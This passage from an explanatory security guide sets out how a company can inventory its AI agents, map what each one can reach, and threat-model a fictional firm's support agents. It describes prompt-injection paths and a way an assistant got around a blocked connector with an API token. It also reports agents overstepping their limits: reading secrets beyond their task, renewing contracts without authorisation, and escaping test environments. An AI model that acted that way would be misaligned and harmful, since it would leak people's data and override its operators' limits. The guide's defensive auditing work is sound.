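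Contracts and invoices are also worth searching. GAO identified several AI tools that IRS officials said the agency had contracted to help build criminal cases, and none was in the agency's inventory.

### Vendor registries

A company may already have an agent registry from a large software vendor, such as Microsoft's Agent 365. Microsoft says this registry automatically includes agents that staff build in three Microsoft products: Foundry, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder. For Foundry, Microsoft promises this only for published agents, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the registry includes unpublished prototypes.

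Somebody has to add agents from elsewhere. Developers can register their own, and an administrator can import others through a feature called registry sync, which Microsoft's documentation describes as a preview that isn't meant for production use. Registry sync supports Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie. The administrator enters a credential for the platform and presses a button to import its agents. Microsoft plans scheduled imports for a later release. For now, the list from each platform is only as recent as the last manual import.

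The import credential needs an inventory entry too. Microsoft's instructions require permission to list, run and delete agents for Bedrock, and administrator access to the workspace for Databricks. A thief who obtained the Bedrock credential could run the company's agents. Listing agents requires much less access, but the registry can also manage them, which is why the extra permissions are included.

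Microsoft also shows agents in Entra, its product for managing identities, but only those with an Entra identity. According to Microsoft, the full inventory is in Agent 365, although some older agent identity templates may not appear there until somebody registers them. An auditor who accepts an export from Entra could get a much shorter list without knowing it.

Microsoft says the registry covers "all agents operating in the organization", but that is true only if every agent enters it through one of these routes. If a Quayside engineer writes a script that calls a model and reads the warehouse with a database password, the registry won't include it unless somebody adds it. Microsoft's Defender software can also detect agents on laptops, but Canale and Soulis note that it works from a list of products, and a home-made script wouldn't be on that list.

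Registry entries can also lack detail. According to Semperis, an identity-security vendor, the minimum details for registering an agent are its name, identity (which is optional), owners, creator, and the dates of creation and last change. A developer can add more, but an entry that meets only the minimum doesn't show what the agent reads or who can write to it. The auditor can use the registry as a list of names but has to find the rest of the record elsewhere.

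### The record for each agent

The table below is the complete entry for Quayside's ticket agent, with the evidence that an auditor would use to confirm each field.

| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of support operations, by name | Written confirmation from that person |
| Purpose | Sort incoming tickets and answer routine ones | The owner's account and the agent's instructions |
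| Identity used | Its own service account, with standing permissions | The account directory |
| Data read | All tickets, attachments and chatbot transcripts; the order histories of all one million customers | The service account's permissions |
| Who can write that data | Customers, the public chatbot and anyone who emails the support address | A test message from an outside address |
| Tools | Open a ticket, look up orders, set category and urgency, route, reply | The agent's configuration |
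| Exits | Replies to the sender | The configuration and a test reply |
| Other agents it can call | The data agent | The configuration and message logs |
| Memory | Notes on earlier tickets, which it keeps for 90 days | The memory store |
| Last use | 12 November 2026 | The ticket system's log of completed actions |
| End date | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews it | The expiry date on the credential |

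The owner should be someone who can answer for the agent today, and that may not be its creator. Obsidian recommends recording the creator as well and checking whether that person's account is still active, because some agents run on their creator's credentials. It also recommends recording who can start the agent, which for the ticket agent is anyone who sends a ticket.

"Data read" should list everything the agent's permissions allow it to read, not just what it normally opens. The list of other agents it can call is only a starting point for working out its indirect access.

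A running program is poor evidence of "last use", and the last completed task is a better measure. When Canale and Soulis scanned the laptop with administrator rights, they found two AI applications' background services, which ran whether or not anybody used the applications.

### Estimating what the searches missed

Even organisations that have to keep an AI inventory often do it badly. In an earlier audit for fiscal year 2022, GAO found that only 5 of 20 US agencies gave comprehensive information about each AI use they reported. The other 15 had some incomplete or inaccurate data. The audit covered all kinds of AI, not only agents. For companies, Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of its own customers, in which security teams could see roughly a third of the AI in use. The vendor sells discovery tools, and its customers may not be typical.

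An auditor can make an estimate for one company by comparing two searches. Suppose a company larger than Quayside searches its service accounts and finds 60 agents, then searches its network traffic and finds 50. Forty agents are on both lists, so the company knows of 60 + 50 − 40 = 70. The traffic search found 40 of the 60 agents on the service-account list, or two-thirds. If it was equally good at finding agents that weren't on that list, its 50 agents are two-thirds of the total:

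$$\hat N = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m} = \frac{60 \times 50}{40} = 75$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of agents each search found, $m$ is the number on both lists, and $\hat N$ is the estimated total. About five agents are still missing. Statisticians call the method capture-recapture. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) derives the formula and explains how it goes wrong.

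The formula assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that an agent on one list is no more likely than any other agent to be on the other. But some agents are hard to find by any method. Suppose the company has another 25 agents that run on employees' laptops, using local models and the employees' own logins. Neither search can detect them, so the counts are still 60, 50 and 40 and the estimate is still 75, but the company has 100 agents.

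Lum and Ball found the same problem in official American figures. The Bureau of Justice Statistics compared two lists of killings by police and estimated 7,427 deaths over eight years, assuming the lists were independent. One list relied partly on press reports, and a death that attracted reporters was probably also more likely to reach the other list. Lum and Ball measured how strongly similar lists depended on each other in five other countries, where they had at least three lists to compare. From this, they estimated the American total at about 10,000.

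The auditor can test the estimate in a similar way. The number of agents that both searches missed is

$$\hat n_0 = \theta \times \frac{n_{A\,\text{only}} \times n_{B\,\text{only}}}{m}$$

where $\theta$ is the odds that search B finds an agent that A found, divided by the odds that B finds an agent that A missed. Independent searches have $\theta = 1$, which gives 20 × 10 / 40 = 5 missed agents. Lum and Ball's corrected total implies a $\theta$ of about 2.4. The same value here would give 12 missed agents and a total of 82, and a $\theta$ of 4 would give 20 and a total of 90. Searches for software may depend on each other more or less than lists of killings do, so a range such as 75 to 90 is more honest than a single number. A third search, using another kind of evidence, would let the auditor estimate the dependence from the company's own data. It still wouldn't reveal agents that none of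 the three methods can detect.

Some errors push the estimate up instead. If one list names an account and the other names a server, the auditor may not notice that they belong to the same agent. Missing four of the 40 matches would raise the estimate from 75 to 83. Two searches of different places, such as laptops and servers, would barely overlap and could make the estimate far too high. The best pair of searches covers the same part of the company using unrelated evidence.

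### Keeping the inventory current

The IRS inventory grew from 10 AI uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, and GAO found that the agency often added entries late. Forty-three uses that began before August 2022 didn't appear in the internal inventory until 2023 or later. Work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats began in November 2022, but it wasn't in the inventory until June 2025. Officials blamed changing requirements and the time it took to explain them within the agency. In 2025 the team that maintains the inventory lost more than three-quarters of its staff, and departures elsewhere made it harder to learn which projects were still active.

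An inventory can also list projects that are not in use. FedScoop reports that the US Small Business Administration gave GAO an internal list from 2024 with 21 AI uses. Officials said that by March 2025, all 21 had been retired or paused, or had never been deployed.

IRS policy requires owners to check their entries at least once a year and whenever a change makes them inaccurate. A yearly check is too slow for an agent that can gain a new tool in an afternoon. An update should follow whenever:

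- somebody creates a service account, key or application grant that can read customer data;
- the agent gets a new model, tool or data source, or becomes able to call another agent;
- outsiders gain a new way to write to something the agent reads, such as an extra text box on a form;
- the owner leaves or changes jobs;
- a supplier has a breach or changes its product;
- the end date passes, or the agent has done no work for 90 days.

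A company may have to register its agents again when a registry changes. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* announced that support for an older way of registering agents would end on 15 June 2026. Agents registered only that way would stop working unless the company registered them again.

Owners will forget some of these updates, so the company also needs to compare the inventory regularly with what is running. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partner agencies in four other countries recommend this. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a program that does it on a schedule. The program reads the activity records that AI systems send to monitoring tools and checks whether each system is in the registry. If a system is missing, the program creates an entry marked for review and asks an administrator to register it properly. The program can't find a prototype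 that sends nothing to those tools, so the other searches are still necessary. It also saves a record of every run, including those that find nothing new, so an auditor can check that the company has kept looking.

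## Working out what each agent can really read

Quayside gave its ticket agent access to two data stores, the ticket system and the order histories. The agent has probably used much less than that. Suppose it handled tickets from 40,000 customers in the past 90 days and opened one order history for each. That is 4% of the million histories its service account can open. If the agent can also call another agent, it may reach stores that its own permissions don't list.

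An auditor can use policy files to see what access the company granted an agent, access logs to see what the agent used, and a graph of connections to see what it can reach. If the agent was granted access it hasn't used, the company can probably remove it without stopping any work. An ordinary permissions review will miss anything the agent can reach without having been granted access to it.

### What the company granted

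The auditor starts with the identity the agent runs under and collects all its permissions, including those from roles and groups. Some data stores keep their own lists of who may read them, so the auditor has to check those too. The agent's token may also have a scope, which limits what anyone holding the token can do with it. A request succeeds only if both the permissions and the scope allow it.

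Two reports on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building and running agents, show why the auditor needs to check both a token's scopes and the account's permissions. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes agents whose tokens had scopes that could extend to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. The agents still couldn't read anyone's email, because Google doesn't grant the matching permissions by default. In *Double Agent*, a report for the security company XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) found a role with permission to obtain access tokens for service accounts, but the scope of the token they extracted blocked this. Checking only the scopes in Unit 42's case, or only the role in XM Cyber's, would have overstated the agent's access. Any scope or permission that is currently blocked is still worth noting in the audit.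 Unit 42 objects that customers can't edit the broad scopes, so a single permission granted later could open a mailbox.

A credential can also grant far more than a task needs. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. The assistant needs two read-only tools in one repository to summarise the open issues there.

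### What the agent used

Access logs show which records an identity opened, if the store logs reads as well as changes. The logs have to cover a period long enough to include rare tasks. If the ticket agent helps with a tax report every January, the access it needs for that report will look unnecessary in a log that covers only the autumn.

The access an agent uses is also an imperfect guide to the access it needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents on 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. A company that sets an agent's permissions to match its logs may therefore preserve access that the agent used but never needed. The logs can also understate usage, because if the ticket agent gets a record through the data agent, the warehouse logs the read under the data agent's name.

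The figures on unused permissions that Parkinson and colleagues cite come from older kinds of software. The 1% for cloud identities is from a March 2023 Microsoft blog post, in which Joy Chik reported results from the company's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*. The post announced new features in Microsoft Entra, so the company had an interest in the result. The 99.8% for GitHub workflows is from an academic paper Koishybayev and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022.

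The 1% is a share of permissions, while the 99.8% is a share of workflows and doesn't show how much excess access each workflow had. Neither figure is a sound estimate for agents, and neither measures what an identity can reach through other systems.

### What the agent can reach

An auditor can work out an agent's effective access with a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links.

Suppose Quayside has replaced the ticket agent's connection to the data agent with one to the log agent, so that it can look up errors that customers describe. The log agent reads the server logs, the application logs and the deployment log, which records each software release. Months ago, a release script printed a database password into the deployment log. The password opens the payments database and the accounts database. The auditor builds the graph as follows:

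1. Draw a node for every agent, credential and data store.
2. Draw a "can read" link from each agent to each store that its permissions allow it to read.
3. Draw a "can call" link from each agent to every other agent that it can send a request to.
4. Search the stores for credentials. Draw a "can read" link from a store to any credential inside it, and from the credential to each store it opens.
5. Start at the ticket agent and follow every link. Repeat from each new node until there are no new nodes to add.

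| Round | New nodes | Data stores reached so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ticket system, order histories, log agent | 2 |
| 2 | Server logs, application logs, deployment log | 5 |
| 3 | Database password | 5 |
| 4 | Payments database, accounts database | 7 |

The ticket agent's effective access is seven stores, although Quayside granted it two. In symbols, the effective access of an agent $a$ is

$$E(a) = \{\, s \in S : a \leadsto s \,\}$$

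where $S$ is the set of data stores and $a \leadsto s$ means that a path of links leads from $a$ to $s$.

This calculation assumes the worst about each link. For a "can call" link, that means assuming the log agent will pass on anything it can read, which would be wrong if it returned only error codes. The same applies to the password. The log agent can only run searches, so it can't log in to a database itself, but it could return the line containing the password to the ticket agent, which could post it in a reply to a stranger, who could then try it. Marking each link as tested, taken from a configuration file or assumed shows readers how much of the total depends on guesses.

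Some agents can also change the graph. Quayside's access agent grants temporary permissions, so it may be able to reach more tomorrow than it can today. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that when permissions can change, it is generally hard to decide whether somebody could eventually acquire a particular one. An auditor can avoid the problem by assuming the access agent already has every permission it can grant. The auditor can likewise treat anyone who can edit an agent's code or tools as having that agent's access, because they can use whatever it can reach.

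### Which link to cut first

The auditor removes one link at a time and repeats the calculation.

| Link removed | Stores the ticket agent reaches | Stores the log agent reaches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 |
| Ticket agent can call log agent | 2 | 5 |
| Log agent can read deployment log | 4 | 2 |
| Deployment log contains a working password | 5 | 3 |

Quayside should first stop the ticket agent from calling the log agent. The ticket agent could then read only the two stores it was granted, and it doesn't need to look up errors to sort tickets. Removing the log agent's access to the deployment log would reduce the combined total from 12 to 6 instead of 7, but the log agent needs that access to answer engineers' questions about software releases.

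Quayside should also change the password the same day, because outsiders can write to the logs that the log agent reads. Together, the two changes leave the ticket agent with two stores and the log agent with three. Deleting the password from the log isn't enough, because anyone with a copy could still use it. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) reports a test in which the security company GitGuardian put nine credentials in a simulated code repository and had an ARTEX agent examine it. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including a key that the next saved change had removed but that remained in the repository's history. The agent's model declined to use the credentials, so the test shows only that the agent could find them.

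One credential can add many links to the graph of what an agent can read. In the ARTEX attack that Microsoft reported, a leaked secret let the attacking agent sign in as a company application and take data from Azure Key Vault, which companies use to store other credentials. Each credential in such a vault needs its own node, and so does every data store it opens.

Cutting a link doesn't keep an agent out of a store if another path leads there. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that the security vendor NordLayer observed with its monitoring product. An employee wanted an AI assistant to retrieve pages from Confluence, the company's internal documentation platform, but the assistant's official MCP connection appeared to block them. The employee asked whether an API token, a credential that software uses to log in, would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that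 it worked. The official connection's block was still in place, so a review of that connection would have found nothing wrong. If employees can create tokens for their assistants, the graph needs a link from each assistant to whatever those tokens can open.

### Routes that reviews often miss

A search index holds a copy of the text it makes searchable. Suppose only six people may open the salary page on Quayside's wiki, but the account that builds the search index can read every page. If the index doesn't copy the list of permitted readers and check it during each search, the data agent can find the salaries and return them to anyone, even though the wiki's settings look correct. The same happens when somebody restricts a page after the index has copied it. The auditor should draw the index as a separate store and assume it contains everything its builder can read until a test proves otherwise.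 One simple test is to put an unusual phrase on a restricted page and search for it from an account that can't open the page.

**Shared memory.** Quayside's ticket agent keeps notes on earlier tickets for 90 days. If the abuse agent uses the same memory store, it can read those notes even though neither agent can call the other. An identity that nobody associates with the memory may also have access to it. Shparaga and Hasson found that the default identity for agents on one part of Vertex AI could read all chat sessions and the agents' memories. The auditor should check which identities can open a memory store as well as which agents normally use it.

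**Secrets in logs and working files.** People often leave credentials in files meant for other purposes. The second NordLayer case began when a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file containing production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system, credentials for a business intelligence service and an access token for GitLab, where the code was stored. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time sent its contents to an outside AI service.

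The assistant later started work on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the configuration file. It then retrieved every environment variable on the computer (settings that programs read when they start), including more passwords. The task needed one token, but permission to read a file covers every line in it. A graph that recorded only "can read configuration file" would have omitted most of what the assistant could read.

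Both cases come from NordLayer, which sells monitoring for such behaviour and didn't name the organisations. They show plausible ways for an agent to gain access but not how often this happens. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports larger numbers for a related problem, from the security company Apiiro. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file. Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub, with 2,539 secrets across 1,994 repositories, about 2% of the repositories containing the file. It also found secrets in chat transcripts and agents' memory files.

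Apiiro counted only files that developers had made public, and those developers were mostly individuals rather than companies. Its count would miss files like these in a company's private repositories, but any internal agent that searches code could read them. Automated scanners are also likely to miss some of them, because scanners look for the distinctive formats of well-known keys, and a password typed into a command can look like an ordinary word.

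**Provider-created identities.** An agent may use an identity that the company never chose. Google creates service accounts called service agents so that its cloud services can work with a customer's data. Unit 42 deployed a test agent on Vertex AI with a tool that requested the credentials of the machine running it. These belonged to the default service agent, which could read every storage bucket (a container for files) in the customer's Google Cloud project, including any unrelated to the agent. The credentials also let Unit 42 download restricted software from Google's own repositories.

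Shparaga and Hasson reached the same default identity in another way. Someone with permission to update an agent could hide code in one of its tools, in their test a currency converter, and use it to take the identity's credentials. They also found that a user with the read-only role "Vertex AI Viewer" could open a command line with full control of the main machine in Ray on Vertex AI, a service for running large computing jobs. From there, the user could take the credentials of a different service agent and read or change data in storage and in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. An auditor who saw only the role's name would have had little reason to suspect this access.

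These tests show what the default identities could read. They don't show that a planted message could produce the same result, because the researchers wrote the malicious code themselves. Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended". Unit 42 shared its findings with Google before publishing its report. By the time The Hacker News covered the report in *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private Artifacts* on 31 March 2026, Google had added an explanation of these accounts to its documentation. Google recommends that customers give each agent its own service account with only the permissions it needs. It has also changed how it deploys some agents, and Unit 42 says that its original code may no longer work. The auditor should look up the identity of each deployed agent and list its current permissions, because an old report or a developer's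 memory of the setup may be wrong.

### Permissions that combine across agents

The graph of calls and reads doesn't show one way that agents can affect each other. Suppose the log agent posts its findings in a staff chat channel and another agent reads that channel. Neither calls the other, but text from the first can influence the second. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such combinations from permissions alone, before anyone runs the agents.

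His method draws a link from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second can read. If two agents can communicate directly, it links them in both directions, because the agent that receives a task sends back an answer that may contain planted instructions. Some products create these connections automatically. ServiceNow, for example, groups agents into a team by default.

Parisel then scores each connection to find those that cross important boundaries. He arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and so on. The distance between two actions $a$ and $b$ on different resources is

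$$d(a,b) = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

where $D$ is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and $F$ is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. If only the whole company contains both, $D = 0$ and the distance is $F/2$. Each level further down divides the distance by four. For two agents that share a resource, the score of the link is the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. The method keeps the link if its score is at or above a threshold that the company chooses.

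An agent's "effective autonomy" is then the set of all actions assigned to it and to every agent it can reach through these links. A system passes if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy includes two actions further apart than a set limit.
- The company has explicitly approved every link.
- No pair of linked agents forms a forbidden combination, such as one agent influencing a decision about its own access.

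Parisel illustrates the last condition with an invented company. One agent requests access to a restricted release and writes evidence into a review queue. A second reads the queue and decides whether to grant the access. The requesting agent can also write a finance report, and the deciding agent can read an engineering policy. Those two resources have a multiplier of 1.75 and their smallest common unit is at depth 1, so the link scores 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219, which equals the example's threshold. Both agents are well within the individual limit of 0.5, so separate reviews would pass both. The method flags them because the requesting agent can influence the decision that gives it access. Quayside's access agent would raise the same concern if another agent could write the requests it reads and then benefit from its approval.

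The threshold is the method's most awkward feature for anyone worried about prompt injection, because it can exclude real attack paths. In the example, the deciding agent can also write to a queue that the requesting agent reads. The method leaves out this link because it scores only 0.014, a low score that results from everything involved being in the same part of the finance department. An attacker could still send planted text along it. If Quayside's ticket agent and abuse agent both belong to the support department, the method could leave out a real path between them for the same reason. An auditor can keep every connection by setting the threshold to zero for the first pass, and use the scores only to decide which connections to examine first.

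The scores also depend on how someone draws the tree. Moving two databases into the same department can cut the distance between them to a quarter without changing who can read either. The distance between reading a record and deleting it is zero, because both actions concern the same resource. Parisel acknowledges this, and also acknowledges that the method ignores time, conditional approvals and the order of actions. A path of several links may not carry any data from one end to the other, since each link can involve a different resource. He describes a positive result as a reason to review a configuration, not as proof that an attack would work.

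A company with 377 agents, each with 100 permitted actions, would need at most about 1.4 billion comparisons, which an ordinary computer can handle. Preparing the inputs is much harder, because people have to describe the resources, label their sensitivity and list which approvals control which data. Parisel offers no method for checking those descriptions, and he hasn't tested the approach on a real company.

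His method also starts from the actions a company has assigned to each agent, so it won't detect a password in a log. At Quayside, it could show the connection between the ticket agent and the log agent but would miss the payments and accounts databases, because neither agent has official permission to open them. An auditor who uses the method should first search the stores for working credentials, then add whatever each credential opens to the actions of every agent that can read it.

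## Building the threat model and deciding which agents are top tier

A graph of effective access shows everything an agent can reach. A threat model adds the people who might exploit that access and the routes they would take. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends following untrusted text from the point where the agent reads it to the action it could cause, then identifying something independent of the agent that limits the damage. An auditor can do this in six steps:

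1. Name the assets that the agent could expose or damage.
2. List who could misuse the agent.
3. Mark every place where outsiders' text enters.
4. Mark every exit.
5. Trace the paths from each entry to each exit.
6. Choose which link in each path to break.

The example here is Quayside's ticket agent, set up as its inventory entry describes. It can open a million order histories, call the data agent, reply to whoever sent a ticket, and keep notes for 90 days.

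### Assets and attackers

The ticket agent's most obvious assets are the order histories, which include home addresses, and the tickets, where some customers paste passwords. It can also reach payment and account details through the data agent. The key to its service account is an asset too. Customers' trust in Quayside's support address is easier to overlook, but it matters because every reply the agent posts comes from that address.

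OpenAI suggests asking which outcomes would be irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to detect. Quayside can't take back a leaked home address and may never learn of the leak. A ticket in the wrong queue matters much less, because somebody can move it.

An outsider needs only an email address to send text to the ticket agent. An employee with few permissions can do the same and knows more about how the company works. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies describe an insider who asks a software-update agent to install a security patch on every device and clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent has permission to delete the logs, so it does. At Quayside, an employee who can't open customer records could email the support address and ask where an ex-partner's last order went.

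A compromised supplier may not need to write anything. The agencies describe a company that connects another firm's scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets. An attacker takes over the component. The agent relies on permission decisions saved at start-up instead of checking each request, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Suppose Quayside's ticket agent runs on a supplier's platform, which stores the agent's service account key. OpenAI, which runs such a platform, says the supplier is responsible for protecting stored credentials and the customer for limiting the access they give. So Quayside has to plan for the theft of that key, even though it can't prevent it.

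The agent may also go beyond its task. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract. In 2026, models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were testing got out of their test environments, according to TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*. In a much more ordinary case, a Quayside customer might ask whether a missing parcel went to the neighbour, and the agent might look up the neighbour's orders to be helpful.

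### Entries, exits and the paths between them

According to the inventory entry, customers, the chatbot and anyone who emails support can write text that the ticket agent reads. The auditor should check this list by working out who could have written each field. Order histories include listing titles, which sellers write, so a hostile seller could put an instruction in a title and wait for a buyer to complain. The agent's notes are another entry point if they include text copied from earlier tickets. The data agent's answers are also an entry point, because customers fill in some of the warehouse's text fields.

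The inventory lists only one exit, a reply to the sender. The notes are a second, slower exit, because information from one customer's ticket could appear in a reply to someone else weeks later. A request to the data agent could also lead to an exit if that agent's chart viewer loads images from the web.

Tracing a path means asking whether text from an entry could cause private data to reach an exit. *Why Threat Modeling is the Best Defense for AI Agents* (2026), from the security vendor Snyk, gives the example of an agent with one tool that fetches logs from software builds and another that posts comments on a public issue page. An attacker hides instructions in the description of a proposed code change. When the build fails, a developer asks the agent to investigate, and it posts four secret credentials from the logs in a public comment. Both tools worked as designed and the agent's credentials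 were valid, so checking each tool separately would have found nothing wrong.

An attack can also cause harm without leaking private data. Somebody could send Quayside a ticket with a customer's address forged as the sender, asking for a reply that contains a scam link. The customer would then receive the link from Quayside's real support address. Email systems reject many forged messages, but not all.

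### Choosing which link to break

A company may first try to make the model better at refusing planted instructions. This helps, but an attacker can keep trying. If an instruction works with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each malicious ticket has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance that at least one works. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, and a real attacker would probably do better by learning from failures. Snyk argues that because the likelihood of a successful attack never reaches zero, companies have to limit its impact. The defence therefore has to block a step of the attack in a way that still holds when the model obeys the attacker.

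Quayside would do better to put the restriction in the service that supplies order histories than to have a person approve every reply. The ticket system, not the model, would attach the ticket number to each request, and the order service would return only the history of the customer on that ticket. The same rule should apply to past tickets. Replies would go only to the email address on that customer's account. If a person had to approve every reply, they would need to notice when an address in a polite, plausible message belonged to the wrong customer, and the agent would save much less work.

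The order service has to enforce this rule itself, because a thief with the agent's key could bypass a restriction in the agent's lookup tool. With the rule enforced there, if Quayside has 1,500 tickets open at a time, the thief could read at most 0.15% of the million order histories at that time.

| Path | Consequence | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger's ticket → another customer's order history → reply | A stranger learns a customer's address and purchases | Return only the history of the customer on the ticket |
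| Stranger's ticket → data agent → reply | Payment and account details leak | Remove the ticket agent's permission to call the data agent |
| Stranger's ticket → agent's notes → reply to someone else | A planted instruction affects other customers for up to 90 days | Keep separate notes for each customer |
| Forged sender or hostile listing title → reply | A customer gets a scam link from Quayside's real address | Allow links only to Quayside's own pages |
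| Employee's request or agent's mistake → another customer's order history → reply | Someone learns a customer's address without permission | Return only the history of the customer on the ticket |
| Supplier's platform → stolen key → order service | A thief copies every order history | Return histories only for open tickets, and replace the key often |

### Two quick tests

Tracing every path takes time, so a company with hundreds of agents needs a way to decide where to start. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a test that takes a few minutes. An agent fails if it can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out. Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", thinks an attacker can easily trick such an agent into sending out the private data.

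Willison lists attacks of this kind on more than a dozen products since April 2023. The vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route the data left by, but they can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources. He says those users can stay safe only by avoiding the combination entirely. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers that rate "very much a failing grade" in web security.

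The trifecta, as originally defined, tests for data theft. It doesn't cover the forged-sender attack, because that attack needs no private data. A strict reading also wouldn't flag Quayside's access agent, because only staff and contractors write its requests and it sends nothing outside the company. But a dishonest contractor could gain access to the warehouse by fooling the agent.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. It draws on Willison's test and on a similar rule for Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

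- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three at once should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions, rather than autonomously. The access agent has B and C, and it has A as well if Quayside counts contractors' requests as untrustworthy, which it should.

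The ticket agent has all three properties. Quayside can't remove A, because reading strangers' messages is the agent's job. Without B, the agent could sort tickets but not answer questions about orders. Without C, it could draft replies for a person to send. Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. For example, an agent could browse the web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening internal systems. The ticket agent can't work this way because it has to reply after reading the order history.

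Meta says that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes, excessive permissions or false information in its answers, and that a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. Meta also acknowledges that some background processes fit the rule badly, because human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. An agent that answers support tickets all night is one example.

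Evoke Security (2025) calls the rule a good starting point but "not enough". It objects that human approval "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". This is too sweeping, since a person can sensibly approve a few large refunds a day, but the criticism is fair when someone has to approve hundreds of routine replies. Meta's presentation also encourages overconfidence. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the diagram labels any combination of two properties "Safe", whereas Meta's text claims only that the rule avoids the worst consequences of prompt injection.

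Applying either test to one agent at a time can miss a leak that several agents cause together. In another Snyk example, a user asks for a report on the five most valuable customers, to be shared on Slack. Because the request contains the word "slack", a coordinating agent selects the agent that posts there before anyone knows what the report will contain. The analysis agent then retrieves names, email addresses and account balances, and the Slack agent posts them in a channel that partners and contractors can see. Nobody planted an instruction, so A is missing and the whole system passes the Rule of Two. Snyk wrote the example to fail and included no check on the data passed between agents, but a busy development team could easily omit it too.

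An auditor can use these tests to decide which agents to examine first, but if an agent passes one of them, that is not a good reason to skip the six steps.

### The OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, published one for AI agents in December 2025. It helps an auditor find threats that a search for leaks would miss. The names below come from *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), and the definitions follow those in the slides for *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026).

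| Risk | Meaning | Example at Quayside |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | A ticket tells the ticket agent to send out someone else's address |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | The abuse agent hides an honest seller's listing after a false report |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent gains or lends authority that it shouldn't | The data agent gives a trainee records she can't open herself |
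| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model or agent is harmful | The ticket agent's hosting supplier installs a tampered tool |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | Planted text changes the code that the data agent runs to draw a chart |
| Memory and context poisoning | False information affects later tasks | A note from one ticket changes replies to other customers |
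| Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages | A program posing as the ticket agent queries the data agent |
| Cascading failures | One error spreads through several agents | The ticket agent labels complaints as fraud, and the abuse agent hides the sellers' listings |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve something because the agent sounds sure | An approver believes the access agent's claim that a manager agreed |
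| Rogue agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose | The access agent gives itself more access to finish a job |

The ticket agent's path table already covers about half of these. Cascading failures and misplaced human trust are the most useful additions, because neither requires data to leave the company. The entries also overlap (AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow involved both goal hijack and identity abuse), so the number that apply to an agent is a poor measure of its danger.

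Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these "are not theoretical risks", but their announcement names no incident for four of the ten: identity abuse, inter-agent communication, cascading failures and human trust. There is plenty of evidence for identity abuse elsewhere, including the thefts through Drift and Klue. The evidence for the other three is thinner, and Sotiropoulos illustrates them with scenarios.

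PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* divides identity abuse into patterns that an auditor can look for whenever one agent hands work to another. A powerful agent may pass all its access to a helper that needs little of it. An agent may save a credential that somebody misuses in a later session. A weak agent may relay a convincing instruction to a stronger one.

PointGuard traces this entry back to "excessive agency" in OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models. Excessive agency was sixth in the 2025 list and is third in the 2026 edition, according to *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026). Meiri, who works for the internet company Akamai, says the new order reflects real incidents and how companies now deploy these systems.

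### The joint government guidance

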